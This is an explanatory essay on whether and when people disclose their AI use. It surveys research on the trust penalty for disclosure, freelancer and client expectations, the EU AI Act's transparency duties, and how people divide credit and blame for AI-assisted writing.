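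Form letters usually don't deceive anyone, because they look like form letters. When a bank thanks "all our valued customers", no customer thinks the manager had her in mind. The more a company disguises such a letter, for instance with imitation handwriting and a mention of the customer's daughter, the more its effect depends on the customer not realising it is a form letter.

These cases show that a convention works only if the audience knows the practice and recognises the message as an example of it. AI-written personal messages have no such convention yet. *Who are you?* describes the norms about revealing AI involvement as unsettled, and the mixed reactions to Sarah Roth's wedding toast support this. A couple could set their own convention, for example by agreeing that either may use AI for thank-you notes to relatives but not for letters to each other. This would remove the false belief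 between them, but their relatives would not know about the agreement.

### Bought toasts and hired apologies

The philosopher Michael Sandel raised similar problems years before ChatGPT, in his work on what money should not buy. In an essay for Boston Review, he describes a website that sold custom wedding toasts for $149, based on a questionnaire the customer filled in, and another that sold ready-made toasts for $19.95. He imagines a groom who cries at his best man's toast and later learns that it came from such a site. Sandel thinks most people would value the toast less, and that its effect may have depended on "an element of deception".

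Sandel also considers the comparison with presidents and rejects it, because a toast expresses friendship and a State of the Union address does not. The simpler reason, based on deception, is that wedding guests expect the best man to have written his own speech. Sandel's reason explains why they expect this, since they want to hear what a friend thinks of the groom and someone who has never met him can't tell them.

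Hired apologies are a better test of whether deception is the real problem. Sandel's lecture *Markets, Morals, and Civic Life* (2005) describes a company in Tianjin, China, whose staff apologised for customers who couldn't face doing it themselves, under the motto "We say sorry for you". Many people would probably find such an apology unsatisfying, but deception can't be the reason, because the recipient would know that the visitor wasn't the offender.

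Sandel argues that buying such things corrupts them by replacing the attentiveness that belongs to friendship with the attitudes of a market. This objection doesn't apply exactly to a free chatbot, since no one pays for the toast. But he seems less troubled by the $149 price than by the best man letting someone else do the thinking, which also happens with a chatbot. Debra Satz, another philosopher, replied in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition* that buying a toast may be tasteless, but that this is no reason to forbid it. The two views are compatible, since one can think less of a best man for buying his toast without wanting to ban the practice.

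### Why openness does not end the objection

The University of Kent reported that participants in Claessens and colleagues' research thought worse of people who used AI for personal messages, even those who admitted it, so dishonesty can't be the whole objection. In a preregistered study of 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found an "AI penalty" both for messages written entirely by AI and for messages people wrote with its help.

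Zhu and Molnar's results don't rule out an objection to dishonesty, because the researchers, not Alex, told participants about the AI. Some participants may have assumed that Alex had meant to hide it and marked him down for that. In the second experiment, however, participants' beliefs about how much mental effort the sender had made and how accurately the message reflected his feelings statistically accounted for the whole penalty. As with any mediation analysis, this doesn't prove that those beliefs caused the penalty, but it suggests that recipients mind what they infer about the sender from his AI use more than they mind his silence about it.

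Senders and recipients may therefore object to different things. A man who gives his wife a chatbot's poem as his own feels guilty because he is misleading her. If she finds out, she may be hurt mainly because he didn't take the time to think about her. Confessing before she reads it would remove his reason for guilt, but she could still be disappointed that he hadn't taken that time. Hass, Givi and Kirk studied what senders feel, while the research on openness concerns what other people think of senders, so the two sets of results don't conflict.

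Deception still matters. If he hides the AI's help, she may rely on the poem, perhaps by forgiving him for something or agreeing to marry him. A false belief then affects a decision that she had a right to make knowing the facts. Telling her would let her decide how much the poem means to her. It would also avoid adding dishonesty, which is a separate wrong, to the lack of care.

Disclosing AI use hurts the sender, who could usually stay silent without consequence. Molnar, quoted by Dolan, asks why people would admit to using AI when they can seem more articulate without anyone suspecting them. Those who can't or won't use it are at a disadvantage. Workers who disclose AI use can also be trusted or paid less.

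### "Only if you would be comfortable saying so"

People are often advised to use AI for a message only if they would be comfortable telling the recipient. Sandel applies a similar test to honorary degrees. He imagines a university announcing at the ceremony that it is awarding the degree in thanks for ten million dollars, and observes that this openness would destroy the honour. A wedding toast fails the same test if it would lose its charm once the best man said who wrote it.

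The rule handles many ordinary cases well. Most people would happily tell a friend that AI had checked their spelling or translated their letter from Portuguese, but would be far less happy to tell her that it had come up with their memories of her mother. The sender also doesn't need a theory about which parts of a message count as its substance, because the rule leads them to consider what this particular recipient would mind.

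But people can be uncomfortable for bad reasons. A dyslexic man may dread telling anyone that AI fixed his sentences, even though the thoughts and memories in his letter are his own. The students in Ling, Kale and Imas's research attributed their peers' silence about AI mostly to shame and the fear of looking incompetent, neither of which shows that those peers had wronged anyone. Where people judge AI users harshly, the rule would forbid harmless help to those who most fear being judged, who may also need it most.

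Someone who sees nothing wrong with an AI-written apology will also pass the test too easily. Even a conscientious sender may be too lenient. Fang and colleagues' participants saw less need for disclosure when they imagined being the writer than when they imagined being the reader. Being willing to disclose the help also doesn't inform the recipient. If Tom would readily admit to using the chatbot but the subject never comes up, his wife is as mistaken as if he had planned to deceive her.

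A better test is whether the recipient would feel misled if she knew exactly what the AI had done. The dyslexic man passes, because his friend would learn only that his spelling is worse than it looked. The cheerful apologiser fails if he doesn't mention the AI, however comfortable he feels. A sender who can't guess how the recipient would react can mention the AI before she relies on the message. Roth told people about ChatGPT too late, after the toast.

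Even the better version tests only for honesty. A man might write to a friend he has hurt, "I asked a chatbot to apologise to you, and here is what it came up with." He misleads nobody, but his friend can still complain that he hasn't apologised.

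## Disclosure at work and in the market

*Disclosure* means telling the recipient, employer, reader or buyer that one used AI. Whether a worker owes a client disclosure depends largely on what the client is paying for. A client who receives a spreadsheet seldom minds who did it as long as the figures are right, whereas someone who receives an apology wants the sender to have done the thinking.

### A result, a person's time or a person's voice

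Someone who orders a translated manual or a working website is paying for a result. If the result is as good as she expected, the use of AI doesn't deprive her of anything. She may still need to know about it when it affects her in ways she can't see, such as when the translator pasted her trade secrets into a chatbot or didn't check a translated safety warning.

If a consultant who charges by the hour uses AI to finish a ten-hour report in two hours and bills for ten, the invoice is false. He would have to bill for two hours to correct it, even if he added a note saying "written with AI". If he and the client had agreed on a fixed price, he could fairly keep the time he saved.

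A reader who subscribes to a columnist's newsletter is paying for that columnist's opinions and sentences, and an AI imitation wouldn't give her those even if she enjoyed it just as much. The same goes for a couple who hire an illustrator because they love the way she draws.

Employers use people's work both for what it contains and to judge who did it. A manager who reads a trainee's market report learns about the market and about the trainee. If AI wrote the report, it may be accurate about the market and still mislead her about whom to promote. Universities and journals also judge people by their writing, and they have their own rules on AI use.

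A buyer can also make AI use matter by asking about it or ruling it out in the contract. A worker who has accepted those terms owes the buyer honesty about using AI, whatever the buyer is paying for.

### How much trust disclosure costs

The *disclosure penalty* is the loss of trust, esteem or pay that results from disclosing AI use. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments that measured the loss of trust, with more than 3,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives the number of participants as more than 5,000. The experiments covered professors, managers, analysts, designers and investment funds, and in all of them people had less trust in those who disclosed AI use than in those who didn't. Trust fell by 16% among students whose professor had used AI for grading, by 18% among investors in firms that disclosed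 AI in their advertisements, and by 20% among graphic designers' clients.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop to *legitimacy*, the sense that someone's way of working is proper for the setting. The grading experiment illustrates this. According to Glessmer (2025), students trusted a teacher who disclosed AI grading less than one who said a teaching assistant had done it. Both teachers delegated the marking, so delegation alone can't explain the difference in trust. Teaching assistants, unlike AI graders, were already a familiar part of university life.

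Observers also trusted an AI that did a task alone more than a person who disclosed using AI for the same task. Schilke and Reimann think this is because people can't tell who is responsible when a person and an AI share the work.

Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had checked its output. In the research on apologies, by contrast, AI help with spelling and grammar did no harm. It made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, but trust fell further when someone else revealed the AI use.

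### When hiding pays

These results create a dilemma for a worker who cares only about her reputation. Suppose that disclosing AI use costs her 1 unit of trust, exposure by someone else costs her 2, and the chance of exposure is *p*. Hiding it then costs her 2*p* on average, so hiding pays whenever

2*p* < 1, or *p* < 1/2.

The losses of 1 and 2 units are invented, but the general rule is that hiding AI use leaves someone better off on average when the chance of exposure is below the loss from disclosure divided by the loss from exposure. If disclosure loses her 1 unit and exposure would end a contract worth 10, that is true only if the chance of exposure is below 10%.

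The length of the relationship also matters. A freelancer who writes one report for a client and has a 5% chance of exposure loses only 0.1 units on average by staying silent. An employee who writes 14 such reports for the same manager has a 51% chance of being exposed at least once, if the risks are independent. If a single disclosure at the start would settle the matter and lose her 1 unit, she would do slightly better to tell the manager then.

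When AI does the work well, people may not suspect that it was used. For *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2025), Long et al. showed 1,500 people AI-generated public health messages. Those who weren't told about the AI didn't suspect it. Those who were told beforehand found the message less credible and retained 17% less of the information, but they still trusted the institution. Finding out afterwards substantially damaged that trust. A health agency that doesn't disclose its use of AI therefore gets its message across better, but risks losing trust if people find out later.

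Writers consider more than their reputation when deciding whether to disclose AI use. In *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?*, Fang and Lee (2025) draw on earlier research to list likely influences, including the chance that readers will notice, official penalties for concealment, the reactions writers expect, how often others disclose, and how much the writer values openness. A writer who would feel guilty about hiding AI use has another reason to disclose it. If guilt lowers her payoff by 0.6 units, she gains from hiding AI use only when the chance of exposure is below 20%. But Fang and Lee also suggest that writers who consider AI use unethical may be less willing to admit to it, so moral disapproval could increase concealment among those who use AI anyway.

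Employers can discourage employees from hiding their AI use by making them more likely to be caught. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* suggests that a compulsory disclosure rule could work if employers enforce it strictly, for instance with AI detectors. But detectors make mistakes. If 20 of 100 employees secretly use AI, and a detector flags 16 of them along with 4 of the 80 who don't, one in five of the people flagged is innocent. Those people may lose as much trust as the ones who did use AI secretly.

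### Avoiding AI when someone is watching

Workers who can't hide their use of AI may use it less, even when it would help their employer. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this by hiring 450 American freelancers on Upwork to sort images into categories. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation, and could then change the answer. An evaluator's feedback would help decide which 30% of them got a second job at double the pay rate.

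For some workers, the evaluator saw only how many of their final answers were correct. For others, the evaluator also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers whose switching was visible switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the others. Their final accuracy was also lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. They spent about two seconds longer on their initial answers, but those answers were no more accurate.

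Workers gave the employer fewer correct answers because they worried about how they looked to evaluators, even though Almog had told them that evaluators would judge only how accurately they were likely to do the same AI-assisted job again. Telling workers that the evaluator knew about their strong record didn't help either.

The workers seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves. At the end of the job, they could choose whether the public feedback on their profile highlighted their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. When the feedback would also reveal their AI use, the share choosing confidence more than doubled.

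Their fear was reasonable. Almog later had some of the workers evaluate others and tied their pay to the future accuracy of the person they were paired with. These evaluators still marked people down for following the AI. Accepting three more recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

Everyone in this experiment knew that the AI was there, so nobody could complain of deception, and nobody was paying for a personal voice. The effect was modest, since workers still accepted most of the recommendations they would otherwise have accepted. But it shows that monitoring can discourage harmless AI use as well as hidden AI use.

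### Paying to punish AI users

Evaluators lose no money by giving a low rating, so it might express only mild disapproval. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) tested whether people would give up money to punish AI users. One group of participants counted emojis in five grids for a bonus of up to £1, and some could look up an AI's answer for each grid. A second group, 491 people representative of the British public, then each received 40p and could spend some of it to reduce the first group's bonuses. Each penny they spent reduced a bonus by five pence, and they gained nothing by spending it.

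The table shows the average share of the bonus they destroyed. They knew the true number of AI answers for some workers and only the worker's own claim for others.

| Grids solved with AI | AI use observed | AI use claimed by the worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Most likely, people thought workers who made less effort didn't deserve the same bonus. They can't have been objecting to errors or cheating, because all the workers in the table had perfect scores and those who looked up answers had broken no rule.

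The punishment was less widespread than the averages suggest. Half the participants destroyed 20% or less of the bonus of someone who had used AI for every grid. Participants also destroyed an average of 9.8% of the bonuses of people who had no access to AI, so part of the destruction had nothing to do with AI. Each participant judged 13 cases in a row, which probably drew attention to the differences between the cases.

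Workers who claimed not to have used AI lost more than workers whom the researchers had observed not using it (11.5% against 9.7%). Suppose people punished a claimed non-user in proportion to the chance that he had secretly used AI for all five grids. The implied chance would be

(11.5 − 9.7) / (35.8 − 9.7) ≈ 0.07.

So participants were only mildly suspicious. Niszczota and Grützner also point out that workers in the study had to say whether they had used AI, whereas most people who don't use AI at work never mention it. An explicit denial may have made participants more suspicious than they would have been if the workers had said nothing.

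Workers who admitted to heavy use lost slightly less than those whose heavy use was observed (32.3% against 35.8%), perhaps because people gave some credit for honesty. But a worker who had used AI for every grid would have lost only 11.5% by claiming he hadn't used it at all, so he would have been much better off lying unless someone could check.

### Will the penalty last?

Schilke and Reimann have written that it is unclear whether the trust penalty for disclosing AI use will fade, and that a workplace where AI use is normal could soften it. The forecast that the penalty will persist however common AI becomes rests mainly on their pooled analysis of their own experiments, which found a smaller but still detectable penalty among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. Reimann told the University of Arizona that even frequent AI users trusted disclosers less.

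The rival forecast is that the penalty will fade as people get used to AI. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for it so far. In late 2025, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed four pieces of code. Each piece had a randomly assigned label that described its author as junior or very senior, and as having used AI or not, so the same code appeared under every label.

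The AI label made no detectable difference to ratings of the author's competence, changing them by −0.03 on a standardised scale, with a margin of error from −0.13 to +0.06. Nearly all the engineers (97.8%) had used AI to generate code themselves, and most were very comfortable with colleagues knowing.

Some reviewers may have missed the AI label, which appeared in the short note accompanying the code. They mentioned AI in 12% of the examined comments on labeled code and 3% of those on unlabeled code, so at least a few noticed the label. The study was not preregistered and covers one company.

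Butler and colleagues also describe research by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where only 41% of engineers had adopted AI. Reviewers there rated authors who used AI 9% less competent on average. The effect came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI (*d* = 0.46, compared with 0.02 among those who had).

These numbers are consistent with either forecast. If adopting AI makes people stop minding it, the average penalty at such a company would shrink to about 0.03 once 98% of reviewers had adopted it. But early adopters may be people who never minded. In that case, colleagues who adopt AI later, perhaps because their manager insists, might still think less of others who use it. The Microsoft result favours the first explanation, because almost everyone there had adopted AI, presumably including some who had once disapproved. The emoji experiment also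 favours it, because regular AI users increased their punishment less as a worker's AI use rose, whereas enthusiasm for technology made no detectable difference.

Parts of the penalty may also fade at different speeds. Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, divide legitimacy into *typicality* (whether this is how people normally do the work), *commitment* (whether the person is dedicated to it) and *authenticity* (whether the result reflects the person's own judgement and values). In their experiments, disclosure lowered all three. Concerns about typicality should disappear as AI use becomes typical, but concerns about authenticity could remain, because a columnist's readers could still want her own judgement even if every other columnist used AI.

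The penalty will therefore probably fade first where people pay for results, as with most code, and last longest where they pay for a particular person's voice. This is a guess based on a handful of studies. Testing it would require asking people, ideally the same ones, the same questions about several kinds of work for years.

#### Does the penalty show that people have a right to know?

Even if clients trust workers less for using AI, that alone doesn't show that workers ought to disclose it. In the Microsoft study, the AI label made no difference, but reviewers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was labeled as the work of a junior author. Few people would conclude from this that engineers have a duty to put their job titles on every piece of code.

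Someone who cares whether AI was used has a claim to be told only if the answer concerns something she is entitled to. A reader who paid for a columnist's own writing has that claim. A reviewer who only has to decide whether some code works has a weaker claim, although knowing that AI wrote it might help her look for the mistakes AI tends to make.

### What freelancers say and what clients expect

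Freelancers face these questions without much guidance. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, interviewed 41 of them and then surveyed 100 more, along with 145 clients. The interviewees fell into five groups:

- 39% disclosed AI use only if a client asked;
- 22% disclosed it with reassurance, for example that they had used AI only for brainstorming and checked everything themselves;
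- 20% decided case by case;
- 12% told clients up front;
- 7% didn't disclose it at all.

Most of those who didn't tell clients they used AI thought of it as ordinary software and weren't afraid of the client's reaction. One compared disclosing it to discussing with a boss which email program to use. Others reckoned that few clients strongly opposed AI, and that the gains in speed outweighed the risk of encountering one who did.

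In the surveys, 25.9% of clients wanted freelancers to disclose AI use without being asked, but only 8.6% of freelancers said they would. However, 40.7% of clients thought disclosure was unnecessary.

Part of the gap comes from a mistaken belief about detection. Nearly two thirds of workers thought clients could usually spot AI use just by looking at the work. On that view, not disclosing it would mislead hardly anyone. But clients rated their own ability to recognise AI-assisted work at only 3.11 out of 5. A freelancer who takes a client's silence as consent may be wrong, because the client may not know AI was used.

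Freelancers may also worry too much about permission. About 78% of clients said they would allow AI use, while 66% of workers believed they were allowed to use it, though the difference could be due to chance.

#### Why written rules often fail

Written rules didn't solve the problem when Hwang and colleagues showed clients' actual AI policies to another 100 freelancers. The freelancers assumed they had more freedom than strict policies gave them and less than permissive ones did. Policies that allowed AI for "minor tasks" were especially confusing. Workers considered drafting an email minor, but clients considered it major if the email was going to a customer. They disagreed about what counts as the substance of a task, as Sarah Roth and David Murray did over her wedding toast.

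Workers were most willing to disclose AI use when a policy welcomed AI use, although many of their clients in those cases saw no need to be told. Where a policy banned AI, clients wanted to hear about any violation, but workers often saw the ban as a reason to keep quiet, since disclosing AI use would mean admitting they had broken the rules.

Hwang and colleagues recommend policies that give examples of permitted and forbidden uses, and a "disclosure ladder" on which the duty to disclose grows with the AI's contribution. Proofreading would require no disclosure, a substantial contribution would require the worker to explain how they used AI, and full automation might need advance approval. The ladder suits clients who pay for results or for a particular voice, but it doesn't determine what to charge when AI shortens a job billed by the hour.

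### Heartfelt marketing and suspected books

Customers can feel deceived when a company sends them messages written by AI. *The AI-Authorship Effect* (Kirk and Givi, 2025) reports seven preregistered experiments on emotional marketing messages. In one scenario, described in Zeller's *Study: Consumers authentically annoyed by AI content*, a salesperson who had sold the participant a set of weights wrote to say how inspiring the purchase was. Participants who learned that AI had written the message said it violated their moral principles. They were less likely to recommend the shop and more likely to switch brands than those who believed the salesperson had written it.

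The effect was weaker when the message was factual, when AI had only edited it, or when the AI signed it. The last result fits Givi, Kirk and Danielle Hass's explanation for guilt about AI-written messages, because a message signed by a shop's chatbot doesn't hide who wrote it.

Disclosing AI use seems to help a company more than it helps a husband who admits that AI wrote his wedding vows. A plausible reason is that customers don't expect personal effort from a company, so they have less to resent once it stops passing off AI's work as a person's. Knowing that a chatbot wrote a message may also lower their expectations. But *Transparency Without Trust*, from the German market research institute NIM, reports that people rated advertisements lower when they were labeled as AI-made, especially for traditional products. People who trusted AI more were less put off.

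#### Accusations in book reviews

Books are a different sort of purchase because readers can't fully judge them before paying and may find nothing about AI on the cover. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, examined 863 reviews that gave Amazon bestsellers three stars or fewer. Only 4.4% included a suspicion that AI had written the book. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI, but that was 13 of 37 reviews, all about three titles. No other category exceeded 6%.

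Some reviewers had good evidence of AI use, such as an author who didn't seem to exist or photographs of the wrong plants. Others had none, or just disliked the writing. Two of the accused books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT. Their authors, like the workers who truthfully said they hadn't used AI, suffered from a suspicion that other people's AI use had created.

Most of the reviewers who suspected AI use also complained about the result. They criticised shallow content and poor presentation far more than other dissatisfied readers did. A few complained about a missing voice, including one who thought a gardening handbook by a well-known author didn't sound like her at all. Better AI might satisfy the first group, but that reviewer wanted the author's own writing.

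Suspicion had no visible effect on sales. The suspected books had a median position of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, compared with 7.0 for the others, a difference that chance could explain. However, Dibia looked only at bestsellers, so the sample would have missed any book whose sales such accusations had ruined. Dibia also cites research on self-published fiction in which books with a lot of detected AI text reached high sales ranks, and none of them disclosed it. As long as readers can't recognize undisclosed AI text, only authors who disclose their use of AI bear the disclosure penalty.

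### What European law requires

The European Union no longer leaves some of these decisions to sellers. Article 50 of its AI Act, which sets out transparency duties, has applied since 2 August 2026. As Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains, an amending law postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency duties.

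Companies that provide AI systems must make sure people know when they are dealing with one, such as a customer service chatbot, unless it is obvious. They must also add a machine-readable mark to the audio, images, video and text their systems generate. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, so it now covers both old and new systems. The duty doesn't apply where AI only helps with standard editing or leaves the user's material substantially unchanged, which roughly matches the line between assistance and delegation.

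Those who use AI professionally have duties too. They must disclose *deepfakes*, meaning AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that people could mistake for real. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Montti (2026) reports in *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions* that publishers can qualify for exemptions. For example, the Act exempts text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

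These rules don't cover most of the cases that trouble people. They don't apply to private use, so Tom can sign an anniversary message written by a chatbot without breaking them. They also don't require a novelist to tell readers that AI wrote a chapter. A machine-readable mark can help software identify AI text, but someone reading the page won't see it. Article 50 doesn't require a freelance copywriter in Paris to tell her client that she used AI to draft a brochure, although her contract may.

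## Credit and responsibility

A copywriter who tells her client that AI drafted a brochure has been honest about it. That still leaves open who deserves the praise if the brochure brings in customers, and who has to answer for it if the prices are wrong. In unaided work, the same person usually feels that the work is hers, signs it, gets the praise and takes the blame. When AI helps, these things can come apart:

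- *psychological ownership*: the feeling that a piece of work is one's own, whatever the law or the byline says;
- *authorship*: the public claim to have made the work, for example by signing it;
- *credit*: the praise, esteem or reward that other people give for it;
- *responsibility for harm*: having to answer for the damage it does, and deserving blame if one was at fault.

Credit and responsibility can go to different people without AI too. When a retired footballer puts his name on a ghostwritten memoir, the ghostwriter may feel that the book is hers, and reviewers who know about her may credit her with its style. But if the book contains lies about a former teammate, the teammate will want an answer from the footballer.

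Psychological ownership is also broader than felt authenticity, since an accountant can see a tax return as her own work without thinking it expresses who she is.

### Whose work it feels like

In August 2026, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues asked people to describe two things they had recently done with AI, one that felt like their own work and one that didn't (*Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, 2026). Respondents felt the work was theirs when they had led the process, rewritten the output or argued with the model, but not when they had only approved what the AI produced. "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge," one wrote. Bad output sometimes helped, because rejecting it showed people what they wanted.

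Respondents were less likely to feel ownership of work they could have done alone. They said they could definitely have managed without AI for 63% of the tasks that didn't feel like theirs, but for only 42% of those that did. Two respondents had long wanted to make children's books or graphic novels but couldn't draw, and they felt that the illustrated results were their own. The tasks that didn't feel like theirs were often routine emails and formatting. People may never have wanted to own those, so AI may not be why they felt detached.

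Understanding the result also mattered. One respondent, who didn't understand much of the code AI had written, said they didn't even feel responsible for it. But customers who lost data because of the code would be unlikely to accept that feeling as an excuse.

Only 52 people completed the survey, and most were highly educated, heavy users of AI whom the researchers had reached through their own networks and social media. Their answers are better evidence of what may affect ownership than of how common each experience is.

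People also sign work that doesn't feel like theirs. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2024) first showed this with AI in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, which reports two studies of 30 and 96 people. Participants didn't consider themselves the owners or authors of text that AI had generated for them, but they also didn't publicly name the AI as its author. Personalizing the text to the user didn't change this. People did feel the text was more their own when they had more influence over it, as in the later survey.

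The gap between who participants felt owned the text and whose name they put on it was even larger when they thought a human ghostwriter had helped them. They were more willing to say that the text belonged to the ghostwriter, and gave similar reasons for signing it themselves. So people's habit of signing text they don't feel they own isn't limited to AI. It also doesn't come from thinking that others have no right to know about the help, since 61.5% of the participants in Draxler and colleagues' second study thought people should have to disclose AI involvement, according to He, Houde and Weisz (2025) in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*.

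### How people divide the credit

To study credit directly, He and colleagues surveyed 155 office workers at their own employer, IBM. Half of the participants imagined writing something for work with an AI system, and the other half imagined writing it with a colleague. They then decided how to divide authorship with this partner in 18 situations, which differed in the type and amount of contribution and in whether the partner acted unasked. The table gives average scores for some of these situations, on a scale from −3 (the participant is the sole author) through 0 (equal authorship) to 3 (the partner is the sole author).

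| What the partner did | AI system | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Revised tone and style | −1.83 | −1.45 |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Wrote about half of the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Turned notes and ideas into cohesive writing | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Wrote the complete text when asked | 1.85 | 2.47 |
| Wrote the complete text without being asked | 2.48 | 2.04 |

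Participants gave a partner more credit for contributing content than for improving the form of the text, and more credit when it wrote more. They also gave an AI system more credit for writing the whole text unasked than for doing so on request. When the AI only offered recommendations, whether it had been asked made no detectable difference.

The AI system usually received less credit than a colleague would have for the same contribution. Chance could explain the differences for new ideas, turning notes into text and writing without being asked, but not the other four differences in the table. Participants' comments suggest why. They said a person had to have the idea, write the prompts, decide what to publish and answer for it afterwards. Some also considered people's effort, while nobody mentioned the AI's.

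On this scale, any credit that the partner doesn't get goes to the writer. These workers therefore thought they would deserve more credit for a text half written by AI than for one half written by a colleague. They may have been generous to themselves because they were imagining their own work. Nearly a third of them developed, designed or studied generative AI at work, which may have made them more inclined than most people to see it as a tool.

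People who judge somebody else's work may not distinguish between help from an AI and help from a person. *Can ChatGPT be an author?* (Formosa, Bankins and colleagues, 2025) asked 602 people about an author who had received a little, a moderate amount or a lot of help with a short novel, from either a person or an AI. The amount of help affected how far participants regarded her as the novel's author and creator and as responsible for it, but whether the helper was human made no difference. The two results are compatible, because He and colleagues asked people to divide credit between themselves and a partner, whereas Formosa and colleagues asked how much belonged to someone else. Readers probably won't give a novelist more credit for a book written with AI help than for one written with the same amount of human help.

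### What people misjudge and forget

To divide credit fairly, people have to know what the AI contributed, and the finished work may not show it. One student can type every word of an essay after a chatbot has proposed its central argument, while another can dictate every point and have the chatbot type it up. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) draw this contrast in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, where they tried to measure who decides what in such conversations.

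Researchers used AI models to break 638 real conversations with chatbots into goals and detailed requirements, and to trace who had introduced or influenced each one. In a request for a day's itinerary in Manhattan, for example, the itinerary is the goal and a rest stop after lunch is a requirement. Users did 75–89% of the work of shaping goals, depending on the type of task, and the chatbots did nearly all the work of carrying them out. Chatbots had a larger part in setting requirements than in shaping goals, contributing about a third of the requirements in academic writing and almost half in data analysis.

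When 10 people saw an analysis of their own conversations with AI, their ratings of who had contributed what shifted by nearly two points on a five-point scale. Kim and colleagues conclude that people misjudge their own part in AI-assisted work. That may be right, but with so few participants it is hard to tell whether people judged better or deferred to an official-looking display.

A record of who did what can't determine how much each contribution should count. In *Who Shaped What?* (Sahni, Dierk and colleagues, 2026), 20 people edited images, sometimes with AI suggesting changes. Fourteen rated their own contribution lower when AI made suggestions. Participants then looked at a map of the image that showed how each part had developed. The map reminded them of exchanges they had forgotten, but didn't always change whom they credited. Some accepted the record as accurate but disputed what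 it implied. For example, a log can show that AI suggested a red sky and that the editor rejected four versions of it, but it can't show whether the suggestion mattered more than the rejections.

#### Honest mistakes about who wrote what

People's memory of what they and an AI each contributed is a poor substitute for a record. In a preregistered experiment reported in *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and write a sentence about each one. Participants used a chatbot for the idea, the sentence, both or neither. About a week later, they saw their sentences again, mixed with new ones, and had to say where each idea and sentence had come from.

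People remembered sources best when they had done everything themselves, and worst when they had used AI for either the idea or the sentence but not both. Compared with unaided work, the odds of correctly identifying the source of an idea were 95% lower when the idea came from AI and the person wrote the sentence, and 86% lower when the idea was the person's own and AI helped with the sentence. Using AI for both steps reduced accuracy less than these figures would suggest, perhaps because people had less to tell apart.

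A drop in odds can sound larger than the drop in correct answers. Suppose someone who had worked alone would correctly identify the source of 95 out of 100 ideas, which is odds of 19 to 1. Lowering those odds by 95% gives 0.95 to 1, or about 49 correct answers out of 100, and lowering them by 86% gives 2.66 to 1, or about 73. The starting figure is invented, but the example shows that the first kind of mixture could make someone with a reliable memory wrong about half the time. Participants also overestimated how well they had done, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

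The experiment used brief answers to somebody else's questions, and people may better remember who thought of the argument in a report they worked on for a month. Even so, it suggests that honest people can give credit wrongly. A consultant who remembers a chatbot's idea as her own will mislead her client without meaning to if she says it was hers. She may also mistakenly credit AI with an idea of her own.

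An employer who asks in December which parts of a June report came from AI is likely to get some wrong answers from honest people. Writing a short note during the work or saving the chatbot conversation would give a more reliable record. Workers who expect others to think less of them for using AI won't like either option.

### Praise and blame for the same report

Suppose Nadia works for a town council and has AI write a report on which of two bridges to repair first. She skims it and sends it to the councillors, who praise its clarity. When she mentions that AI wrote it, they are less impressed with her, because she seems to have done very little. Later, an engineer discovers that the report overstates how much weight one bridge can carry, and that lorries have damaged the bridge as a result. Nadia says again that AI wrote the report, but the councillors still hold her responsible because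 they think she should have checked it.

Her work on the report was the same in both months, but using AI lowered her credit in March without lowering her blame in June. This is the *credit–blame asymmetry*, the idea that using AI makes it harder to earn credit for a good result but no easier to escape blame for a bad one. The proposed reason is that a person has to contribute skill, effort or creativity to earn full credit, and AI reduces the need for all three. Carelessness is enough to deserve blame, and she can be just as careless with AI as without it.

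*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether using AI changes how much credit or blame people give a writer, in a preregistered experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who produced a blog post, skimmed it and published it. Robin had used a standard language model such as ChatGPT, a model personalised by training on Robin's earlier writing, or no AI. The post then either helped many people or spread harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

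The table shows how many points AI use added or took away, compared with Robin writing the post without AI. Asterisks mark differences larger than chance would be likely to produce. Singapore is missing because a programming error spoiled the comparison with unaided work there.

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
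| United Kingdom | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

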